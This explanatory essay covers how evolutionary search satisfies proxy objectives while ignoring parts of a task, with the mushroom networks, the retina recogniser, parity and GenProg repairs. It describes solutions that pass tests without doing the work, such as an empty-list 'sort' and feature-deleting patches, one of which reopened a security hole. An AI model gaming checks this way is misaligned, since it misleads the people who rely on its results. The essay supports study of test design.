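# Proxy objectives and ignored inputs in evolutionary search

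## How evolutionary search can leave out part of a task

An evolutionary algorithm improves solutions to a problem by copying them with small random changes and keeping the copies that do better. Engineers use such algorithms to design lenses, repair faulty programs and find gaits for walking robots. The designer first writes a formula that scores each solution's behaviour, as a stand-in for the real aim. The algorithm selects solutions using only this score. If the formula is a poor stand-in, the search can end on a solution that scores well but skips part of the task or ignores information the task seems to require.

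### The mushroom experiment

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) provide a clear example in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*. They wanted to know how a neural network can learn a second skill without losing the first, so they evolved small networks in a simulated world of food and poison. Each network has ten inputs. Eight of them each indicate that a particular item is present, but not what it looks like. Four of these items appear in summer and four in winter. The ninth input fires when the network has eaten something nutritious, and the tenth when it has eaten poison. A single output determines whether the network eats.

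In each season two of the four items are food and two are poison. The experimenters redraw which are which for every simulated lifetime, so no network can start life with the answers. It has to try an item, register the consequence and adjust its own connections. A lifetime lasts three years, with two seasons per year and five days per season. Each day the network encounters each item once, for a total of 120 decisions per lifetime. The score is the number of food items eaten minus the number of poison items eaten, over four lifetimes.

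*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how an early version of the experiment went wrong. The paper collects anecdotes from the field, and all three experimenters are among its authors. High-scoring networks appeared that had almost no connections or internal neurons, and most of the sensory input had no effect on their behavior. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks could score well by simply reversing their most recent reward.

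When food and poison alternate, a network can do well with the rule "eat, unless the last item brought a reward", which needs the reward signal but none of the eight item codes. The network eats a piece of food and gets a reward, so it leaves the next item, which is poison. Leaving it brings no reward, so the network eats the item after that, which is food. If the sequence begins with poison, the network eats that first item and makes no further mistakes.

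The experimenters solved the problem by randomising the order, and the published experiment shuffles the four items every day. The order is still partly predictable because each day has two items of each kind, so after a food item, the next item that day is poison two times out of three. But even a candidate that kept a perfect count of what had already come that day would choose correctly only about 71 per cent of the time if it ignored the item codes. In the more successful of the two versions that Ellefsen and colleagues published, the median network scored 0.94 on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and eating everything gives 0.5, so those networks must have been using the item codes.

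Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from ninety submissions for being surprising, so the mushroom case is good evidence that evolutionary search can leave out part of a task, but it doesn't show how often this happens. They do say that the most common surprise in such experiments is probably a divergence between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### The loop and its vocabulary

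Nothing in the procedure that produced these networks examines how a network gets its score. Ellefsen and colleagues took much of their method from Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, and the steps are much the same in both experiments:

1. The program generates a population of random networks, 400 of them in the mushroom experiment and 1,000 in that of Clune and colleagues.
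2. It evaluates every network by running it on the task and computing its score.
3. It selects parents. Clune and colleagues draw two networks at random and let the better one reproduce, so a high score brings more offspring on average.
4. It varies the offspring. Each one is a copy of its parent with random mutations; in the 2013 experiment a copy has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection, a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and smaller chances of a change in the strength of each connection.

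The program then returns to the evaluation step with the new population, and repeats this for 20,000 or 25,000 rounds. This avoids having to try every possible network. Clune and colleagues put the number of possible networks for their task at about 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to check. The drawback is that the search moves in small steps, guided only by the score. A mutation that brings a network closer to what the designer intended, without improving the score, has no advantage over one that does nothing.

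This kind of loop is called *evolutionary search*, and each proposed solution in the population is a *candidate*. The candidates here are networks, but in other cases they are circuits or programs. The *cost function* is the formula that turns a candidate's behaviour into the number the search improves. For the mushroom networks, it could be poison eaten minus food eaten, which the search would make as low as possible. Biologists and many engineers reverse the sign and call the number fitness or a score, so that higher is better.

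A *test case* is one input with a required output, such as "item 3, poisonous in this lifetime: leave it". The cost function usually has several parts, and each part is a *term*. The error on one test case can be a term, and so can the number of connections in the network, if the designer wants small networks. Before adding the terms together the designer multiplies each by a *weight*, so that the total cost is

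C = w<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub>

where the t's are the terms and the w's the weights. With a weight of 1 on each wrong answer and 0.01 on each connection, a hundred connections cost as much as one mistake. (Neural networks have weights of their own, in a different sense; "connection strength" avoids the confusion.)

An *input channel* is one source of information that a candidate could use, such as the reward signal or the code for item 3. An *ignored channel* is one whose value makes no difference to what the candidate does, as with the item codes for the networks that relied on the alternation. A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that the designer uses in place of the real goal. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from the early 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He used average ground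 speed over ten seconds as a proxy for walking, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

### Three reasons for an ignored channel

An evolutionary search can return a candidate that ignores a channel the designer thought essential. The cause may be a *wrong preference* in the cost function, a *plateau* on the way to the full solution, or a *gap in the tests*. Designers naturally blame the cost function, and sometimes they are right, but a repair that works for one of these causes may do nothing for another.

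With a wrong preference, the cost function scores the candidate that ignores the channel better than one that uses it, no matter how many situations the designer tests. This happens when using the channel increases another term in the function. If ignoring the channel adds e to the weighted errors and subtracts s from the other terms, the candidate that ignores it scores better whenever s is larger than e. A longer search doesn't help, because even a perfect search would return that candidate.

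The mushroom experiment had a version of this problem too, in a treatment where Ellefsen and colleagues selected for few connections as well as for good eating. Their algorithm considers the connection count in a set share of its comparisons between candidates, rather than adding it to the eating score. At a share of 75 per cent the networks did well, and preliminary runs at 25 and 50 per cent looked similar. At 100 per cent the algorithm produced what they call "pathological solutions", which performed worse than networks evolved with no connection cost at all. They do not report which inputs these networks had dropped, but selecting for fewer connections clearly favours ignoring inputs, since a network with no connections uses none of them. Clune and colleagues used the same 100 per cent setting on a different task without harm, so the range of safe values differs between experiments.

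An evolutionary search can also stall on a plateau, where the full solution has the best score but the steps towards it do not improve the score, so selection does not favour them. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied this with Avida, a software environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. A program that performs a logic operation on strings of bits runs faster and so leaves more copies, which takes the place of a written cost function. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations, EQU, must output a 1 wherever two strings agree, which requires reading both strings. Performing EQU multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, compared with 2 for the easiest operations.

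When the experimenters rewarded all nine operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler operations made little difference. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and no particular simpler operation was necessary. When the experimenters rewarded only EQU, by the same amount as before, none of 50 populations evolved it. Longer runs might have produced it, but the contrast is hard to explain by anything except the missing rewards for simpler operations.

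The parity problem is the clearest example of how intermediate steps can add nothing to a program's score. In this problem, a program receives six bits and must say whether the number of ones is even. A program that ignores one of the bits gives the same answer to any two inputs that differ only in that bit. That answer is right for exactly one of the two, because flipping a single bit always flips the correct answer. The 64 possible inputs form 32 such pairs, so the program scores 32 out of 64, however well it uses the other five bits. A program that ignores all six bits and always answers yes gets the same score.

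Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, sampled ten million random programs of each length for this problem, and about 90 per cent of them scored exactly 32. Programs that always give the same answer made up 18.6 per cent of the total, so they account for only part of that peak. All the sampled programs were built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR. When Langdon and Poli added exclusive-or, which is itself the parity of two bits, the scores spread out and complete solutions became common enough to measure. Parity was still not easy to solve. *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems* (Langdon and Poli, 1998) describes the landscape of programs made only from the appropriate building block as a "needle in a haystack".

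The alternating mushrooms belong under the remaining heading, a gap in the tests. In such cases the cost function is sound and the search may be quite able to find the full solution, but a candidate that ignores the channel does as well on the test cases as one that uses it. In the mushroom world it did slightly better, because a network that learns has to taste some poison to identify it, while a network that alternates makes at most one mistake. The experimenters kept the formula, food minus poison, and changed only the order of the items. Networks that learned then scored higher than networks that alternated, which shows that the problem was a gap in the tests and not a wrong preference.

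Lehman and colleagues also describe a simpler example of this gap. GenProg, a system that repairs computer programs by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list. An empty list contains nothing out of order, so the program passed the tests while ignoring the numbers it was supposed to sort.

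When two candidates tie like this, the search can end on either, but the simpler one usually has an advantage. A rule that uses one input needs fewer connections than a rule that uses nine, so random mutation is likely to produce it sooner. Once its descendants fill the population, selection doesn't favor a more elaborate candidate with the same score.

A designer who can write a full solution by hand, even a clumsy one, can quickly tell these situations apart by scoring it with the same cost function. If it beats the evolved candidate, the search failed to reach it, probably because of a plateau. If it ties or loses, the designer can compare the two again on a wider set of test cases, keeping the formula unchanged. If the hand-written solution now wins, the original tests probably had a gap. If it still doesn't win when the tests cover every situation the designer cares about, the formula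 itself probably rewards the wrong thing.

One experiment can have more than one of these faults. Shuffling the items closed the gap in Ellefsen and colleagues' tests and made learning the best strategy, but many of the networks they selected for performance alone still failed to learn the items of one season or both. In preliminary runs, they could not reliably get working networks at all unless they gave extra credit to candidates whose choices differed from everyone else's. They attributed this to the many local optima in learning problems, which are points where every small change makes the score worse.

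### A recogniser with eight pixels

A smaller task makes it possible to do all the calculations. Clune and colleagues used it in their 2013 experiments, and it goes back to work by Kashtan and Alon in 2005. A recogniser receives eight pixels, each black or white, four on the left and four on the right. On each side, some of the sixteen possible patterns count as valid objects, and the two lists of valid objects differ slightly. The recogniser must answer yes if both sides contain a valid object, and no otherwise.

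The task divides into two halves and a final AND, and an engineer would build a network that way. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that networks evolved for this problem usually lack separate parts for left and right, even though the search could benefit from the division. Whether a network has separate parts is a different question from whether it uses both halves of the image, since a network without them can still read all eight pixels.

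Eight pixels allow only 256 images, and Clune and colleagues tested every network on all of them, so the tests had no gaps. If an image has a valid object on each side, changing the right half to something invalid changes the correct answer from yes to no. A recogniser that ignores the right half gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two images wrong. If a search still settles on such a recogniser, either another term in the cost function offsets the penalty for the omission or the search is stuck on a plateau. The size of that penalty depends on how many of the sixteen patterns on each side count as valid.

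## Working out what a partial solution would score

Verbancsics and Stanley (2011) use the same eight-pixel recogniser in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT* and state that eight of the sixteen patterns on each side are valid. A designer can use that number to work out what a half-finished recogniser would score before running any search.

Eight valid patterns on each side give 8 × 8 = 64 images with a valid object on both. The right answer is yes for those 64 images and no for the other 192, so a candidate that ignores the image and always answers no is right 75 per cent of the time. The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved can do this with no connections, only an output node with a suitable threshold.

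The *blind baseline* for an input channel is the best score any candidate can reach without using that channel. A candidate that reads the left half perfectly but ignores the right half can score no higher than the blind baseline for the right half. To find the baseline, the designer groups the test cases that look identical without the channel. A candidate that ignores the channel has to give the same answer to every case in a group, so its best choice is the most common right answer in that group. The baseline is the total score from these answers across all the groups.

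A candidate that ignores the right half can only sort the 256 images into sixteen groups of sixteen, one for each left pattern. In eight of these groups, the left pattern is invalid, so the correct answer is always no, and the candidate answers all 128 images correctly. In the other eight, the left pattern is valid, and half the images need a yes and half a no, so the candidate gets 64 of the 128 correct whichever answer it gives. Its total is 192 out of 256, or 75 per cent.

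A recogniser that has learned everything about the left half scores exactly as well as one that has learned nothing. The full solution scores 100 per cent, but the obvious first step towards it does not raise the score. Each time a candidate starts accepting another valid left pattern, it gets eight more images right and eight others wrong, so the whole of that first step is a plateau.

Selection doesn't oppose these steps either, so a population can drift along the plateau by chance. Once a candidate outputs yes for every valid left pattern, progress becomes easy, because each invalid right pattern it then rejects adds eight correct images to its score. A candidate can also improve without crossing the plateau. If it outputs yes only for one particular valid left pattern combined with one particular valid right pattern, it scores 193, one more than always answering no. In general, a candidate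 that recognises *a* valid patterns on the left and *b* on the right, and outputs yes only when an image contains one of each, scores 192 + *ab*. The calculation therefore rules out a reward for learning one side first, but not for improving both sides together.

A designer can do the same calculation for a single pixel. The sixteen left patterns form eight pairs that differ only in that pixel. If one pattern in a pair is valid and the other isn't, a recogniser that ignores the pixel will get one of the two wrong for each of the eight valid right patterns. So ignoring any pixel that affects whether a pattern is valid causes at least eight mistakes.

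Knowing the score for doing nothing also helps when reading results. Clune and colleagues write that they generated more than two billion random networks and that the best of them gave the correct answer for only 62 of the 256 images. This can't be a plain count of right answers, since an unconnected network can get 192. Either they counted in some other way or the figure is a mistake, so it is poor evidence about how well random networks do on this task.

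### Changing the form of the error

So far a candidate has had to answer yes or no. Suppose instead that it can output any number between 0 and 1. The target is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loss is the average squared difference between output and target.

Under squared error, the best output for a group of images that a candidate can't tell apart is the share *p* whose correct answer is yes, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*) in that group. A candidate that ignores the whole image does best by always outputting 0.25, for an average error of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A candidate that reads only the left half does best by outputting 0 when the left pattern is invalid, for an error of 0, and 0.5 when it is valid, for an average error of 0.25. Each case occurs half the time, so the overall average is 0.125. The full solution has an error of 0.

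The first step, learning the left half, now improves the score by removing a third of the error, although the left half alone still can't establish that the answer for any image is yes.

The table gives the results for this task and for an exclusive-or (XOR) task, in which the recogniser must answer yes when exactly one of the two halves is valid.

| Task and measure | Ignores everything | Uses the left half only | Uses both halves |
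|---|---|---|---|
| AND, share correct | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| AND, squared error | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| AND, absolute error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| XOR, share correct | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| XOR, squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The row for absolute error, the distance between output and target, shows that graded outputs are not enough by themselves. The best output for a group is still 0 if most of its images need a no and 1 if most need a yes. A candidate therefore gains nothing by outputting 0.25, and the plateau returns.

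When the designer counts wrong answers, the lowest possible error rate for a group is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. On a graph, this rises in a straight line until *p* = 1/2, then falls in a straight line. Reading the left half splits one large group with *p* = 1/4 into two equal groups with *p* = 0 and *p* = 1/2. All three values lie on the same straight line, so the average error rate doesn't change. Information raises the count of right answers only when it makes a different answer strictly better, and knowing the left half never makes another answer strictly better than no. The lowest possible squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), a curve with no straight stretch, so any split into groups with different values of *p* lowers the average. A candidate can therefore get a better squared-error score by knowing that a yes has become more likely, even when no is still as good a guess as any.

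Switching to squared error only helps if the candidates can produce outputs between 0 and 1. For a logic circuit whose output is always 0 or 1, the squared error equals the share of wrong answers, so the scores stay the same. Other ways to break the tie include giving the 64 "yes" images more weight.

### Why XOR stays flat

Squared error doesn't help with XOR. The correct answer is yes for half the images whether or not the left pattern is valid, so the left half on its own carries no information about the answer. A candidate that reads only the left half does best to output 0.5 every time, as it would if it had read nothing. No other formula that scores each image by its output and target can reward a candidate for reading only the left half either.

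Parity, where every bit is essential, is the same problem with more inputs. Poli, Page and Langdon note in *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes* that programs made only from XOR, or only from its opposite EQ, either solve the parity problem or score exactly half marks. Such a program works out the parity of whichever bits it includes, and if it leaves out even one, it is right half the time. Collins (2004) lists a third case, where the program computes the opposite parity and gets every answer wrong. Langdon and Poli found a needle in a haystack even with the ideal building block because there are no scores between half and full marks for the search to follow.

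But a candidate doesn't have to be perfect on one side and blind on the other. Suppose a recogniser for the XOR task judges each half separately and then combines the two judgements. Let *a* be the share of left patterns it judges correctly and *b* the share of right patterns. Its final answer is right when both judgements are right, and also when both are wrong, because the two mistakes cancel. The share of correct answers is

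*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1/2 + 2(*a* − 1/2)(*b* − 1/2)

If the recogniser is guessing on the right half, *b* is 0.5 and improving *a* does not change the score. If it classifies three quarters of the patterns on each side correctly, it scores 62.5 per cent, and any further improvement on either side raises the score. The flat part is the region where at least one half is at chance, so the search has to do slightly better than chance on both halves before selection can help.

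Poli and colleagues made that kind of partial progress easier without changing the cost function. Their programs can use all sixteen logic functions of two inputs, each stored as a table of four bits, and a mutation flips one bit in one table. This changes the function's output for only one of its four input combinations, whereas swapping AND for NAND would change it for all four. They report that an earlier version of this approach solved parity with six inputs at an effort of 17,000 evaluations, using a population of 50. The estimate for standard genetic programming, the usual method of evolving programs, was about 70 million evaluations. The method differs in several other ways, including how it combines parents, so smaller mutations can't explain the whole improvement. A program that ignored one of the six bits scored 32 out of 64 under both methods, so the baseline score alone isn't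 enough to predict how hard a problem will be.

### What happened in the retina experiments

The recogniser is usually called the *retina task*, and Kashtan and Alon used a population of 600 networks for it. Clune and colleagues scored their networks by the percentage of correct answers, the measure that gives no credit for one half alone. They ran the AND version 100 times for 25,000 generations each, selecting only for performance in 50 runs and also against connections in the other 50. Their main measure of connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, which the algorithm used in a quarter of its comparisons.

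Networks evolved with the connection cost did better than those evolved without it. The median network with the cost was perfect, and the median without it scored 0.98. To collect 50 perfect networks, the experimenters needed 110 runs with the cost and 320 without. The plateau gave reason to expect the opposite, because if two networks both score 75 per cent, and one reads the left half while the other has no connections, the unconnected network wins whenever the algorithm considers the cost.

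So the cost can't have kept most populations stuck at doing nothing. Perhaps they took the route on which both sides improve together, where a helpful connection raises the score and the cost doesn't count against it in most comparisons. Clune and colleagues suggest that the networks did better because they were smaller, and so had fewer connection strengths to get right, and because a mutation disturbs less of a network with separate parts. They also checked whether any second objective would have the same effect, by giving each network a random number and selecting for high numbers as well as performance. Both performance and the separation into parts were significantly better with the real connection cost.

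The two sets of networks also differed in structure. In 39 per cent of the runs with the connection cost, the best network had one internal node that classified the left half perfectly and another that classified the right half perfectly, which never happened in the runs without the cost. When the experimenters moved perfect networks to a new task, answering yes if *either* side had an object, those evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt and the others took 65. The new task needs the same two classifications but combines them differently, which is a small change if separate parts of the network already make them.

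Neither Clune and colleagues nor Verbancsics and Stanley report a network that solved one side and ignored the other. The scores make it unlikely that many of the finished networks in the AND experiment did so. A network that ignores one half of the image can't score above 75 per cent, and Clune and colleagues say their algorithm routinely found solutions that scored 93 per cent or better. The median network evolved for performance alone made about five mistakes in 256. Ignoring even one pixel that matters causes at least eight mistakes, so that network must have used every such pixel on both sides. Shuffling one half of the image after the run would test this more directly, but the score is enough here. One-sided networks could still have appeared and died out in earlier generations.

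Verbancsics and Stanley used a version of the task that gives credit for each side separately. Their networks have two outputs, one for the left pattern and one for the right, and the score depends on the sum of their distances from their targets. A network can therefore improve its score by learning the left side alone, and it doesn't need a final AND. By the reasoning so far, this version should be easier.

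The task was hard for most of the methods they tried. They used HyperNEAT, which evolves a formula that generates a network's connections from the positions of its nodes, whereas Clune's group evolved the connections directly. With 500 candidates, 5,000 generations and 100 runs per method, the standard version found a perfect solution in at most 12 per cent of runs. Several variants levelled off between 76 and 82 per cent correct on average. When the experimenters had evolution determine separately which connections should exist, and started it with a preference for connections between nearby nodes, the success rate rose to 67 per cent. Applying that preference only to the left-right direction raised it to 91 per cent.

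The cost function was the same in all these runs, so the difference must come from what the search could easily produce. The baseline gives the score of a partial solution, but a population may still have no easy way to reach that solution. Verbancsics and Stanley report that the preference for nearby connections was nearly essential to solving the task, but that the score did little to encourage it at the start.

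The stalled networks probably used both sides of the image. As the experimenters describe their measure, an image counts as correct only if the network judges both halves correctly. A network that guessed one half would therefore score at most 50 per cent, well below the weakest variants' average of 76. If the experimenters instead averaged the scores for the two sides, the limit would be 75 per cent, and the weakest variants could include a few networks that ignored one side.

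Changing the task during the run can also remove a plateau. Reading the left half adds nothing to the score when the task is "left and right", but when the task is "left or right" it raises the score to 75 per cent, from 25 per cent for always answering no. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* derives the same effect mathematically, though *The variability of evolvability* found that the effect of changing environments on the best score differed a lot from one pair of tasks to another.

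### When the reward is smaller than the noise

All these figures depend on the search measuring each candidate's score exactly. The retina experiments did this by testing every network on all 256 images. In larger tasks a designer can test each candidate only on a sample, so some of the difference between two scores is luck. The mushroom networks, for instance, were scored on four randomly drawn lifetimes.

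In the squared-error version of the AND task, learning the left half lowers the true cost by 0.0625. If each candidate is scored on its own random sample of *n* images, the measured difference between a candidate that has learned the left half and one that ignores the whole image has a standard deviation of 0.25/√*n*. With 16 images, the standard deviation is also 0.0625, and the better candidate wins roughly 84 per cent of comparisons. With four images, it wins about 69 per cent.

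This is for the whole left half at once, which is far more than a single mutation is likely to achieve. A more realistic first step is a candidate that correctly outputs 0 for one invalid left pattern and 0.25 for everything else. That lowers the cost by about 0.004. If each candidate has its own sample, it takes around 6,200 images for this gain to equal one standard deviation. With a few dozen images, selection between this candidate and one that always outputs 0.25 is close to random, so the theoretical slope is in practice another plateau.

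The designer can remove most of this noise by showing every candidate in a generation the same images. The two candidates' results then differ only on images with that one left pattern, where the improved candidate always does better. It wins the comparison if the pattern appears, which happens on average once in sixteen images, and ties otherwise. Where candidates can't share test cases, as with physical robots that never start from exactly the same position, the remaining options are to run more trials or to reward a larger step.

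## Adding tests to the cost function

When an evolved solution leaves out part of the task, programmers usually add test cases for the missing part. For example, GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The programmer could keep the tests on order and add a few that compare the numbers in the output with the numbers in the input. The empty list would fail every new test, and a correct sorting program would have the best score. But the search moves in small steps, so it can stay with the empty list if the programs between it and a correct one score worse.

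### The acceptance condition

Let each old test have a weight of 1 and each new test a weight of *w*. A mutation makes the program pass *g* more of the new tests, but it also breaks *b* of the old tests that the program used to pass. The score rises by *wg* and falls by *b*, so the mutated program beats its parent only if

*wg* > *b*

Suppose there are 100 old tests that check order and 5 new tests that check contents. A mutation restores part of the sorting code, so the program returns real lists again. The program now passes three of the five new tests, but it puts the numbers in the wrong order in eight of the old ones. With equal weights, the mutation gains 3 and loses 8, so selection rejects it. Selection keeps it only if *w* is greater than 8/3, or about 2.67.

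| Program | Order tests passed | Contents tests passed | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | 100 | 0 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Half repaired | 92 | 3 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Fully repaired | 100 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the empty list scores 100 out of 105, or 95.2 per cent, while failing every test the programmer added. Someone who looked only at the total could mistake it for a nearly finished program.

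If a first step breaks nothing, *b* is 0 and any positive weight is enough. If it passes no new test, *g* is 0 and no weight is large enough, so the new tests only add another plateau. This happens easily when a test is strict. A program that returns nine of the ten required numbers fails a contents test, just as a program that returns an empty list does. Grading the test by the share of numbers present would give the first program some credit.

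Selection is usually partly random, so a mutation that fails the condition can survive for a while. Its descendants then have to reach a better score before they die out.

### The number of tests is a weighting

Putting three copies of each new test into the suite has the same effect as giving each a weight of 3. The mutation then gains nine passes and loses eight, so selection accepts it. The number of tests for each behaviour therefore sets its weight, even if the designer never writes one down. With 100 tests on order and 5 on contents, order makes up 95 per cent of the score. Twenty near-duplicate tests, such as ones that all sort short lists of positive numbers, will tend to pass or fail together, so they act much like one test with a weight of 20.

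Adding tests in the existing proportions doesn't change how the candidates compare. With 200 order tests and 10 contents tests of the same kinds, the half-repaired program would gain about 6 and lose about 16, so selection would still reject it. In the retina task, if the designer draws 5,000 images at random instead of using each of the 256 once, the recogniser that always outputs "no" and the one that uses only the left half still tie at about 75 per cent.

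A different mix of images does separate them. On the retina plateau, *g* and *b* are both 8 for each valid left pattern that a recogniser starts to accept. If every "yes" image appears twice, *g* rises to 16 and *b* stays at 8, so each valid left pattern the recogniser learns raises its score. The suite then has 320 cases. Always answering no gets 192 of them right (60 per cent), and reading the left half gets 256 right (80 per cent).

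Doubling the 128 images whose right half is invalid helps with XOR. The left half alone decides the answer in those images, so a recogniser that reads only the left half gets 256 out of 384 right, or 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one that reads nothing. Doubling the "yes" images doesn't help, because each left pattern appears in eight images that need a yes and eight that need a no. In both tasks, the designer creates a slope by choosing which existing cases to repeat.

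### What happened in program repair

Automated program repair is the best-documented trial of adding tests. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) describe a system that repairs a program using its existing tests. At least one failing test represents the bug, and the passing tests represent the behaviour a repair must keep. GenProg builds candidate patches by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program, and it stops when a candidate passes every test.

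GenProg scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the tests it passes, with one weight for tests that the original program already passes and another for tests that expose the bug. If the only bug-exposing test had a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, a candidate that passed it could break nine other tests and still score higher than the original program. That candidate could become a parent, but GenProg would not accept it as a finished repair, because a repair has to pass every test.

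GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 produced the right output on the tests GenProg had used to accept them. GenProg accepted the rest because of faults in the test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error, and GenProg accepted 137 wrong patches as a result. For the PHP interpreter, the script that ran each test was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success. Extra tests using the same scripts would have had the same faults.

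Of the 414 patches, 5 were correct, and they covered two bugs. Of the 110 that actually passed their tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting a single piece of code or making a function return early. Qi and colleagues found that often one test exposes a bug in a feature that no other test uses. Deleting the feature makes the failing test pass and breaks no other tests, so *g* is 1, *b* is 0, and the patch gets the best possible score at any weight. A proper repair gets the same score but usually requires a more specific change. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code.

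Qi and colleagues tried to close this apparent gap in the tests. They corrected the test scripts and, for each patch that had passed its tests but was wrong, added a test that exposed the fault. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seeds. The new runs produced 13 patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. The researchers added two more tests to rule those out and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

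Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for this. First, GenProg may be unable to build the correct patches, in which case adding tests would not help it find them. It can only delete and copy existing statements, and they cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers in which only 3 to 17 per cent could have been assembled from existing lines. The search space of SPR, a later repair system, includes correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) likewise lists a shortage of correct patches in the search space as one reason earlier systems performed poorly.

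The second explanation is a plateau. Most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test, so a half-finished repair typically has a *g* of 0 and gets no credit, whatever the weight. Qi and colleagues point out that the search can then become little better than random. RSRepair, which makes random changes without evolving them, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. GenProg's developers had already tried to address the plateau by giving credit for partial progress within a test, such as keeping a variable nonzero where a correct run would.

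The reruns can't distinguish between these two explanations, but results from another system, Prophet, suggest that the choice of patches to try mattered a lot. Prophet learns from past human patches which kinds of change tend to be right and tries those first. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the same 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two.

They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by forcing an "if" condition to be always true or always false, inserting an early return, or deleting a statement. For the bugs where it found a patch, it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to check. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two. Its results are like a blind baseline for a test suite, because they show how many bugs a tool can appear to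 fix without writing any new logic. If a repair tool does no better than Kali, there is little evidence that it can repair anything.

Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, also built SPR and Prophet, so they had an interest in the comparison. But GenProg's developers chose the bugs, and Qi and colleagues supply a failing test that anyone can check for every patch they call wrong. They also expect deletion to work less well with test suites that cover the faulty features better. GenProg's developers have since written, in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), that many of GenProg's design decisions mattered less than its demonstration that a program could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs at all.

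### Repairs that fit only their own tests

Large C programs rarely come with a second, independent set of tests, so Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used student homework for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' course in C. Each program had one set of tests written by the instructor and another generated by a tool to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. The researchers used GenProg to repair a program with one set, then ran the result on the other.

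GenProg patched about 60 per cent of the programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. By construction, every patch passed all the tests GenProg used. On the held-out tests, the median patch passed 75.0 per cent and the mean was 68.7 per cent. If a program already passed most of its tests before patching, the patch was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

To see whether more tests would help, Smith and colleagues gave the tools 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the instructor's tests. They kept the ratio of passing to failing tests roughly constant in each sample, so the hidden weighting stayed about the same while the coverage changed. Patches made with more tests did better on the held-out set. The trend was statistically clear, but Smith and colleagues say that none of the relationships they found had a large effect size.

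The origin of the tests made a much bigger difference. Patches GenProg made using the instructor's tests did far better on the tool's tests than patches made using the tool's tests did on the instructor's. The two sets were similar in size, with six to ten tests per program, so the number of tests can't explain the difference.

In one of their examples, a student had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. The submission handled every case except the one where the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second, so it failed one of GenProg's six tests, (2, 0, 1). GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless the first and third are equal. Only (2, 0, 1) among the six tests has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number is the median. The patched function therefore passes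 all six tests, but for (6, 2, 8) it returns 8 instead of 6. The student's function passed six of the instructor's seven tests before the repair and five afterwards.

With a different random seed, GenProg used the same six tests to make another patch, which returns the third number only after the checks for the other two have failed. This patch keeps the student's equality checks, which Smith and colleagues call incorrect. The checks are harmless, because when two of the three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median, so the second patch is correct for every input. Both patches pass all six tests, but one more test, such as (6, 2, 8), would have separated them. Adding a test would probably have worked here, since GenProg had already built the correct patch.

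The instructor's versions of these programs are 13 to 24 lines long, and Smith and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to large programs. The students' own final submissions also failed held-out tests, at a rate that did not differ significantly from GenProg's, so fitting the tests too closely is not unique to evolutionary search. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, only how many their programs passed, which is roughly the information the search gets from its score.

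According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers responded to such findings mainly by strengthening the tests, with several tools that generate new inputs to catch wrong patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried this on 224 bugs in Java programs. The generated tests could change the patch a repair tool produced, but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. Automatic generation is also difficult because, as Smith and colleagues mention, a tool can easily invent a new input but still needs a source for the right output, and the faulty program is an unreliable one.

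### The jumping creatures

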